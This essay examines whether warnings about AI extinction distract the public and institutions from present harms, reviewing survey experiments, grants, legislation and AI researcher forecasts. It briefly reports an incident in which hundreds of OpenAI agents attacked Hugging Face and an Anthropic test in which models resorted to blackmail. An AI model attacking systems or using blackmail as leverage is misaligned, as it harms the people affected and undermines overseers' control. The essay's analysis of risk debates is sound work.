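The evidence against distraction is stronger for capability. On the five-point scale in Study 3, the headlines raised the rating for existential risks by 0.25 and the rating for immediate harms by 0.12. If each gain in concern about extinction came at the expense of immediate harms, the second rating would have fallen by about 0.25. The same rough calculation puts the effect on immediate harms between about 0.02 and 0.22, before any correction for multiple tests.

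*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" in her announcement of the paper, and argues that if she was biased at all, it was against the result she found. This is a reasonable point in the study's favour. But the title's claim that worrying about one danger makes people worry more about others has little support in the paper either, since only the Study 1 rise in perceived capability survived the correction.

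Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

### What the design leaves out

Participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same survey. Critics who fear distraction are usually thinking of months or years of coverage. Over that time, a small effect could build up or fade as readers grow tired of the subject, and neither would show in a single session.

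Rating scales also let a participant give both extinction and misinformation a nine, whereas someone with one free evening or $50 to donate has to choose between them. If distraction happens mainly when people have to choose, ratings won't show it. Hoes and Gilardi also measured other outcomes, including whether participants signed a petition for responsible AI development, but they base their case against distraction on the three ratings.

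The control group saw no headlines, so comparing it with the extinction group shows the effect of reading extinction stories rather than nothing. Critics often fear that these stories will replace ones about present harms such as biased software. A test of that fear should compare the extinction group with people who read about immediate risks, because concern about those risks would fall partly from not reading about them.

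A single text may also be too weak to change many beliefs about AI. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates made people at most slightly more worried and didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. The article quotes Menon as calling beliefs about automation "stubborn". If beliefs about present harms are similarly stubborn, that might partly explain why reading about extinction didn't lower concern about them in the Zurich experiments.

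Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for political ideology and gender, but people who take paid online surveys may still differ from everyone else. The data are also from the first half of 2024. Two years later, more than 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes. Headlines about losing control of AI may affect people differently when they have a recent example in mind.

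### A newer experiment with longer texts

No independent team seems to have repeated the Zurich experiments. In a September 2026 review, Freire and colleagues still use them as their only experimental evidence about distraction in individuals. They think the result weighs against a simple distraction effect.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest newer evidence, although it addresses a different question. The study analysed the answers of 815 Americans who read seven or eight pages about AI between January and May 2026. Most read neutral explanations, either in language that makes AI sound human ("how they think") or in plainer terms ("the mechanisms behind them"). A separate group of 97 read a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, an article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and an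 Anthropic report on models that resorted to blackmail in tests.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and, unlike p-values, can provide evidence that nothing changed. After reading the Doomsday packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, with a Bayes factor of more than 147,000 to 1 in favour of a change. Their views on whether AI would match or replace human workers barely changed, with a Bayes factor of about seven to one in favour of no change.

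This is modest evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, because reading about catastrophe didn't make people dismiss the prospect of AI taking over human work. But the questions were about what AI will be able to do in 10 to 20 years and whether people would prefer it to a human doctor or teacher, not whether they worried about losing a job. The Doomsday packet also mentioned present problems such as false information, so it wasn't purely about extinction.

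Answers about losing control were inconclusive, probably in part because the questions changed. Participants considered mild statements before reading, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and stronger ones afterwards, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. A participant could become more worried and still agree less with the second set than with the first. The questions on safety testing also changed, which weakens the finding that readers lost confidence in such testing.

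The main part of the experiment bears on the belief that signs of a mind in AI make people fear losing control. Human-sounding language made little or no difference to most opinions. This included opinions about losing control when Hou and colleagues analysed descriptions of language models and recommendation systems together, but the result for language models alone was inconclusive. A text's claims about AI seem to have mattered more than whether its verbs made AI sound like a person, at least over a single session.

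### Which messages would make people act

The question matters to campaigners, who have to decide which danger to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

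The researchers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, want a public movement that demands stronger rules on AI, so they are not neutral. But they also believe extinction is a real danger and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, which gave them little reason to want the extinction theme to fail. However, its failure does support their recommended strategy of starting with everyday harms and building towards rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

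Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and weakest of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, separates messages well because people can't rate everything highly. But the study measured what people said would make them act, not whether they did, and many people who say they would write to a politician never do.

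The scores are also relative. One theme would come last even if every message were inspiring, so last place doesn't mean that talk of extinction leaves people unmoved or puts them off. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score. The abstract's claim that existential risk is the weakest theme across all demographics is too strong, because the theme ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

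The threat to jobs may also mobilize people less than the scores suggest. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. If the last explanation is right, a real incident should make the danger easier to believe.

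*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, offers some support for that prediction. The firm held focus groups on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026, in which participants used dials to register their reactions to a script. In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script instead described the Hugging Face attack, which most participants hadn't heard of, and catastrophic risks suddenly seemed plausible to them.

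Focus groups are too small and informal to measure the size of such a change, and Engagious does not report how many people took part. The script also changed in other ways. For example, it admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may be partly why participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Still, extinction may no longer be as weak a message as it was in October 2025.

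The Engagious script moved from present problems to the Hugging Face attack and then to future catastrophe, on the theory that familiar concerns would make the later ones more credible. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This shows that campaigners don't have to choose between the two kinds of danger, but it doesn't test the distraction hypothesis, because every participant heard about both.

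### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a 13-minute talk, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people, roughly half the audience.

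Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose by only about six points, from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, which makes the change look larger than it was.

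The audience for Soares's weekday evening talk on AI extinction risk was not representative of the public. Before the talk, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the objections, but admit that two people are weak evidence. They also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and a convincing speaker might have made some people feel they had known less than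 they thought.

The event had no control group, and participants may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour. It probably made some people more worried about extinction. The results can't show whether this reduced their other concerns, because the survey had no questions about bias, fraud or jobs. Adding those questions, and asking them again a month later, would have made it a much better test of whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

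### From readers to institutions

A randomised experiment can measure a text's average effect on its readers under the test conditions. The Zurich studies do this well enough to show that a strong, immediate distraction effect in individuals is unlikely. But parliaments and research funders don't base their decisions on the average response to headlines, so a foundation could move a grant from research on biased hiring software to research on AI takeover without any member of the public changing their mind.

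The connection between public opinion and policy may be especially weak for AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public gives low priority. Very few voters rank AI among their top issues. The views of a few dozen officials, donors and editors may therefore matter more than those of an ordinary reader who has seen five headlines, and none of these experiments studied such elites as a group.

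Researchers could get closer by briefing a random half of a group of officials on extinction and then asking all of them to divide a fixed budget between present and future risks. The officials would have to trade one against the other, which rating scales don't require. But with an imaginary budget, they wouldn't face lobbyists, deadlines or the risk of losing an election over a bad decision. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* approaches the institutional version of the question by looking at what politicians have done.

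## Whether money, coverage and law have moved away from present harms

A month after the extinction statement of May 2023, the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes their suspicion that such talk is a magician's sleight of hand. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the arguments for regulating them. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, they also complained that it encourages nations to race each other and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

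This is the institutional version of the distraction hypothesis, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on individual readers can neither confirm nor refute.

### What critics say institutions are missing

Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender made the case at more length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The existing harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They accuse company laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They cite as an example the voluntary commitments that AI companies gave President Biden in summer 2023, which they call toothless and too concerned with theoretical dangers.

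A company might prefer that kind of promise because guarding against a hypothetical catastrophe costs little this year, while paying artists for training data would cost a lot. Hanna and Bender describe what regulators heard, but they don't identify a rule that regulators dropped because of it. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies are saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

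In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) make the same charge against international diplomacy. They argue that Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process both put speculative catastrophes ahead of documented harms. They also say that the communities AI harms most have little say in how governments regulate it. They reviewed 167 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and sorted the harms into 14 categories affecting individuals, society or the natural world. A substantial share of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination.

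The review shows that governments had plenty of research on present harms to draw on, but it doesn't measure how much attention they gave it, and its literature search ended before the summit. The large number of papers on bias suggests that researchers had not abandoned the subject by 2023. However, the search was designed to find papers on harms, so it can't show how their number compares with the number of papers on extinction.

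*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Blake Richards and three other researchers, offers a simple explanation of how talk of extinction could influence institutions. Institutions, like people, have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it. A few prominent warnings could therefore draw a whole policy community's attention in one direction.

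The way people define AI safety might also draw institutions away from present harms, though less visibly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that people often define the field as mainly or only about catastrophic harms from future systems. A funder with a programme on "AI safety" could then reject a project on biased medical software without deciding that bias matters less. This is probably the most believable form of institutional distraction, because it doesn't require anyone to be cynical.

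### A low bar for a very large danger

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the *Nature* editors overlooked a basic rule of risk management. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He calls this "big bang, low bar". For example, an emergency room admits many patients whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than examining several without one.

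Price compares the editors to the managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 after overruling engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. Seven people died. NASA managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a limit at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which is roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. A one in 1,000 chance of AI causing extinction would be 10,000 times that limit. The comparison is loose, since airlines run their risk about 100,000 times a day and nobody knows how often humanity would run the risk from AI.

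One objection is that the rule would let anyone demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He defends relying on their judgement by arguing that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either. Experts are divided about AI, but he thinks this still favours caution, because wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it.

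This is a good answer to anyone who calls extinction too speculative to discuss, but a weaker answer to the charge of distraction. The editors could accept it and still complain that regulators had stopped working on biased software. The rule also doesn't determine how to divide a budget, since a danger can deserve some attention without deserving most of it. Price admits that time and money are limited and recommends that the same community work on both kinds of risk.

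### Four things extinction talk is supposed to do

Torben Swoboda and six colleagues examine the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they have a stake in the question. They reconstruct the argument from articles in the popular press as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets company executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract institutions from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

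Their argument is strongest on investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both attracted investors and alarmed people. Funding and alarm would then have risen together even if neither affected the other.

They point out that company heads have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. That explains why AI executives are included in policy discussions, but it doesn't rule out that warning of extinction gives them more influence.

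Their reply on how companies frame the debate is the least convincing. They note that Google took its image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. They conclude that companies worry about present embarrassments and prefer to restrict discussion of all harms. But a company could stop its staff from discussing the harms of current products and still talk publicly about superintelligence.

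Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content in 2024. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. These are counterexamples to the claim that politicians focus only on future harms, though they come from one country and a period of about a year.

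Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because one side doesn't always gain attention at the other's expense. They allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic text from a model's training data helps with present harms, but on some views of existential risk it would do nothing to reduce that risk. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". That seems right, but the claim could still be true, and critics would have a hard time supporting it even if it were.

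### Searches, followers and grants

Much of the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues cite comes from one study, which an AI governance researcher posted in late 2023 on a forum for effective altruists. Many people in that movement work on existential risk or give money to reduce it, so readers there would like to hear that their cause does no damage. The researcher admitted being closer to their side than to the critics'. But the study was unusual in checking for such damage at all, and it reported some results that went against its conclusion.

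One indicator was Google searches for 14 topics connected with present harms, including algorithmic bias and the names of well-known critics. After the wave of warnings in spring 2023, interest in 11 of the 14 was higher than in the months after ChatGPT's release. The researcher then used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. Most of the estimated effects were close to zero. The clearest negative effect was for copyright, where a rise in existential risk searches of one standard deviation (a measure of how much interest usually varies) went with a fall of about 0.3 in copyright searches. The researcher treats copyright as the only possible exception among the harms, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1, and its range of likely values excluded zero.

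The model works only if nothing else drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely. A televised argument between someone who fears extinction and someone who thinks the fear is hype would lead viewers to look up both, and the model would count interest in one side as an effect of interest in the other. The second indicator, Twitter followers, has a similar weakness. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan gained followers faster around that time, but all three were known for criticising talk of extinction. Some of the new followers may have been interested in that dispute rather than in news about biased software.

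Grants are better evidence because they involve real choices about money. The study compared what two American foundations gave to three organisations that work on present harms. Spreading each grant over the years it covers gives these annual amounts:

| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
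| Ford to DAIR | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

All three rose. DAIR is Hanna's institute, so at least one organisation that complains of distraction received more from Ford after the warnings than before. The table leaves out cases with a grant in only one of the two years. For instance, MacArthur gave DAIR $1 million over two years in 2021, but the study's data include no 2023 grant from MacArthur to DAIR. Foundations can also take months to decide, so grants from August 2023 may reflect trustees' views from the previous winter.

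Later announcements also suggest that money has not moved away from present harms. In November 2023, ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on these harms. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on how AI affects workers, democracy, education and culture. But neither figure shows what the foundations would have given if nobody had warned about extinction, and wealthy donors also fund work on existential risk.

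The best evidence for the critics is the British summit. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with bias, misinformation and job losses. There is some sense in this division, but it works only if those other processes address these harms, and a government can cite those processes without funding them.

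Narayanan used to make the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out in 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also thought the fear about policy had not come true. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, although they generally wouldn't cooperate. He is still a well-known sceptic about AI taking control, so he had little reason to concede this unless he believed it.

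### Coverage, by share and by amount

Space on a front page is limited, but the total number of news articles is not fixed. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI one year and 5,000 the next, and the share about present harms falls from 40% to 20%. Critics could correctly say that the share has halved, and their opponents could correctly say that the number of such articles rose from 400 to 1,000. Several studies that Allaham and colleagues cite found a sharp increase in news about AI.

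Existential risk came fifth of six kinds of harm in Allaham and colleagues' ranking, so it is hard to argue that extinction had pushed all other harms out of the news by October 2024. But the ranking pools almost three years of coverage, so it cannot show whether attention moved from one harm to another during that time. Showing that would require comparing the months before the 2023 warnings with the months after.

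Counts of coverage are also a poor measure of investigative journalism, the kind critics have most reason to protect. Reporters helped expose the Dutch child benefits scandal and bias in COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. An editor who moved one investigative reporter from stories like these to interviews about extinction would hardly change the totals. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists include reporters who invite predictions of disaster among those who distract the public from present risks.

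### Laws on both kinds of danger

Legislation is probably the fairest test of whether institutions have moved away from present harms, because lawmakers' time is limited. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have acted on both present harms and the risk of losing control of AI.

| Measure | Main target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Both | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
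| California bills on deepfakes and fake content, 2024 | Present harms | Newsom signed them |
| California bill on the largest models, 2024 | Catastrophic risk | Newsom vetoed it |
| US Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Present harms | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Makes developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
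| EU duties for high-risk uses | Present harms | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | Present harms | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Adds duties for developers of the most advanced models |
| California ban on AI-only firing decisions | Present harms | Stops employers from leaving a dismissal entirely to AI |

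The EU's postponement of its AI Act duties on "high-risk" systems is the example critics could use most easily. In the Act, "high-risk" refers to uses such as hiring, credit and policing, where a bad system can ruin someone's life but does not threaten civilisation. Companies had expected the first of these duties in August 2026. The EU delayed them but kept the duties on systemic risk from the most capable models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. Someone who looked only at these two decisions would conclude that Europe had put catastrophic risks ahead of present harms.

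The European Commission, however, justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready and that it wanted to reduce the burden on business. The amendment that delayed the duties also introduced the ban on AI-generated intimate imagery. Industry pressure explains the pattern at least as well as fear of extinction does, since the high-risk rules affect thousands of employers and banks, while the rules on the most capable models affect only a few developers.

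The American measures don't show lawmakers abandoning present harms either. California acted on deepfakes before it acted on catastrophic risk, and it has since restricted automated dismissals. But defenders of existential risk work lost one of their main examples when Trump revoked Biden's order. Present harms lost some federal attention because the new administration wanted fewer restrictions on AI, a reason that had little to do with concern about extinction.

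Counting the rows wouldn't settle much, because a ban that prosecutors enforce matters more than a reporting duty everyone ignores, and some measures are hard to classify. For example, a duty to report serious incidents could reveal a fraud as well as an AI system's escape from control.

#### What would have happened otherwise

Even a complete list of laws couldn't show whether talk of extinction caused any of them, because it wouldn't show what lawmakers would have done without that talk.

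Comparing the number of laws on present harms passed before and after the extinction statement can't by itself show whether talk of extinction distracted legislators, because other events also affect how many laws pass. Suppose a legislature passed six such laws in the year before the statement and ten in the year after. ChatGPT had just reached millions of people, and many were complaining about cheating, fraud and fake images. Without the talk of extinction, the legislature might have passed 14 laws, in which case the talk prevented four. If it would have passed only seven, the talk helped to produce three. A fall from ten laws to six wouldn't prove distraction either if a new government had come in promising to deregulate.

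Comparing similar legislatures would help show whether debate about extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms. If two American states had similar politics and similar complaints about AI, but only one held months of hearings on extinction, a later difference between their laws on deepfakes or hiring would be some evidence of the hearings' effect. It wouldn't prove the hearings caused the difference, because states choose their hearings for reasons that may also shape their laws. Interviews with legislative staff could show whether, for example, a committee shelved a bill on automated hiring to make room for one on superintelligence. One well-documented case would be better evidence of distraction than editorials, though it wouldn't show how often this happens.

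Even perfect data would not settle the whole argument, because people call something a distraction when they think it matters less than what it displaces. A campaigner who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will see any hearing on it as wasted time, while one who puts it at one in ten may think there should have been more. The researcher behind the 2023 study concluded that the two sides should argue about the size of the risks instead.

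### When present harms add up to a catastrophe

The distraction hypothesis treats present harms and existential risk as competing concerns. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could grow into existential risk. In the usual picture, which she calls decisive, a very advanced system causes one abrupt disaster. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken a society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

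For example, fake videos might lead people to distrust both news and officials, automated attacks might make banks and hospitals unreliable, and layoffs might add to political anger. A society could survive any one of these, but all of them together might leave it unable to cope with a disputed election or a new disease that it would have withstood ten years earlier. None of this requires an AI that is conscious or superintelligent, or that wants anything.

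The philosopher Toby Ord rules this out by definition, because he counts only a single decisive event as a "catastrophe", not a combination of events that are bad only in sum. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar distinction when he told CNN in 2023 that his fears differed from the ethical concerns of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". He may be right about each of those concerns taken separately, but Kasirzadeh argues that they can interact.

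Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had made a related case before ChatGPT existed. They borrow Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. War between great powers is the standard example. They trace several routes by which existing AI could play this part:

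- Rivalry over AI could raise tension between nuclear powers and tempt developers to skip safety work.
- Recommendation algorithms that spread falsehoods could weaken the public response to a pandemic or to climate change, as happened on a smaller scale with COVID-19 vaccines.
- Cheap surveillance could help a repressive government make itself permanent, which counts as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if everyone survives.

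These routes are plausible, but nobody has worked out how likely they are. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and famines, so the claim that a collapse would be permanent needs more support than the claim that AI makes societies more fragile. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how much damage is too much, and without a threshold it's hard to know what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

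If the hypothesis is even partly right, the quarrel over distraction matters less, because work on misinformation or surveillance would also reduce existential risk. People on both sides of the extinction debate have made this point. Richards and his co-authors in Noema think existential risk from superintelligence is an illusion, yet they expect that work on present concerns would also counter longer-term dangers. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two AI researchers who take the danger of extinction seriously, make much the same recommendation in TIME (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, August 2023).

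The drawback of this common ground for people who work on present harms is that it supports work on harms that might add up to a collapse, such as misinformation and cyberattacks, but does little for work on those that won't. A woman whose classmates put her face into fake pornography has suffered a serious wrong, even though it brings civilisation no closer to ending. The harm to her justifies Europe's ban. If funders began to judge every harm by its contribution to a future catastrophe, they might well neglect cases like hers, and critics would have a much better example of distraction than any they have now.

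Attention can also shift from loss of control to present harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention that during the COVID-19 pandemic, some writers worried that governments were too preoccupied with the emergency to deal with climate change and nuclear proliferation. An AI scandal that affected millions of people could similarly distract regulators from work on loss of control.

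## Surveys of AI researchers and the growth of concern

AI Impacts has the longest record of how likely AI researchers think it is that AI will cause human extinction. The group surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. Researchers answered the fourth survey about 19 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so the results aren't a reaction to that summer's events. AI Impacts didn't publish them until that September, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

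For each survey, AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published in leading AI venues. These were the conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and have been five conferences and a journal since 2023. The 2024 figures come from a detailed account by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, and a dash marks a result that Portfolio doesn't give.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
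|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | About 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Median chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Not asked | 5% | 5% (mean 16.2%) | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
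| The same, caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI | Not asked | 10% | 10% | – |
| The same as the general question, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | – |

AI Impacts first reported 2059 as the 2022 survey's forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), then moved it by a year after cleaning the data and changing its code. Both dates are still cited.

### Dates moved before risk estimates did

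Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast time until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years had simply passed, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion, nearly all of it after 2022. The forecast date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five by the end of 2024. The 2022 survey was taken before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the 2023 survey after it.

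The 2042 date combines many researchers' forecasts and is not one that a typical researcher named. Each respondent gives three estimates, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's estimates, average all the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. A change between surveys that use the same method is therefore more reliable than any one date.

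The forecasts also depend on how AI Impacts asks for the three points. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and supply the years, while the other half get fixed years and supply the probabilities. In 2023 the first group put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. This gap is larger than the revision between 2022 and 2023. Opinion had still shifted, since AI Impacts gives both versions equal weight and even the second group's 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

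Researchers give much later dates when AI Impacts asks about occupations instead of tasks. HLMI covers every task, so it should arrive at about the same time as machines that can do every job. In 2023, however, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every job by 2116, almost 70 years after their date for HLMI. In 2024 the date was 2098, 56 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that people may give later dates for occupations because the question follows others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, or because they think of physical work or of employers adopting the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such gaps among the weaknesses of expert surveys. A journalist could accurately use the 2024 survey to report that researchers expect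 machines to match all human work by 2042, or that they don't expect it until 2098.

Forecasts for particular tasks hardly moved during the 13-year jump. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, and in 2023 researchers expected AI to achieve them an average of one year earlier than they had in 2022, though the expected date moved later for 11 of them. Researchers already expected many of these tasks within ten years, so those dates had little room to move earlier. Still, the contrast suggests that the jump came more from a changed general impression of AI than from a task-by-task reassessment of what it could do.

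Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the median answers to all three risk questions that AI Impacts repeated stayed at 5%, 5% and 10%. The typical respondent apparently didn't see earlier arrival as more dangerous, or at least not enough to change the answer, though many people assume that having less time to prepare increases the risk.

### How a median can double when little has changed

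Risk estimates rose in 2024. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. People who guess at a probability tend to pick round numbers, such as 5% or 10% rather than 7%. The median therefore stays the same while opinion shifts a little, then jumps when the middle person moves from one round number to the next. In this invented example, 100 people answer in each of two years, and the only difference is that four people move from 5% to 10%.

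| Answer | People in the first year | People in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 22 | 18 |
| 10% | 18 | 22 |
| 40% | 30 | 30 |
| **Median** | 5% | 10% |
| **Mean** | 15.2% | 15.4% |

The median answer of 100 people can double from one year to the next even if only four of them change their answers, and only slightly. This happens if, when the answers are ranked, the 50th and 51st are both 5% in the first year and both 10% in the second.

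The change in the real survey was somewhat larger, with the mean rising by about two points. Six people in the example would also have to move from 10% to 40% to produce that rise, and the median would still be 10%. But the real surveys don't follow the same people from year to year. Some of the increase could come from a different mix of researchers replying, or from chance, since the answers vary so widely.

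The share of researchers who put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more is a steadier measure. In 2023 it was between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question. In 2024 it was 51% across the three versions of the question, so any rise was at most about 13 points. About a quarter of respondents in 2024 put the chance at 25% or more.

#### Which questions can be compared

The 5% figure from 2016 and the 10% figure from 2024 answer different questions. In 2016 AI Impacts asked only about "extremely bad outcomes" if HLMI exists, with extinction as an example. It later added questions about extinction or disempowerment that don't assume HLMI will ever arrive. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also warns against using a 2019 follow-up by other researchers to fill the gap between 2016 and 2022, because they changed the definition of HLMI and reworded many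 other questions.

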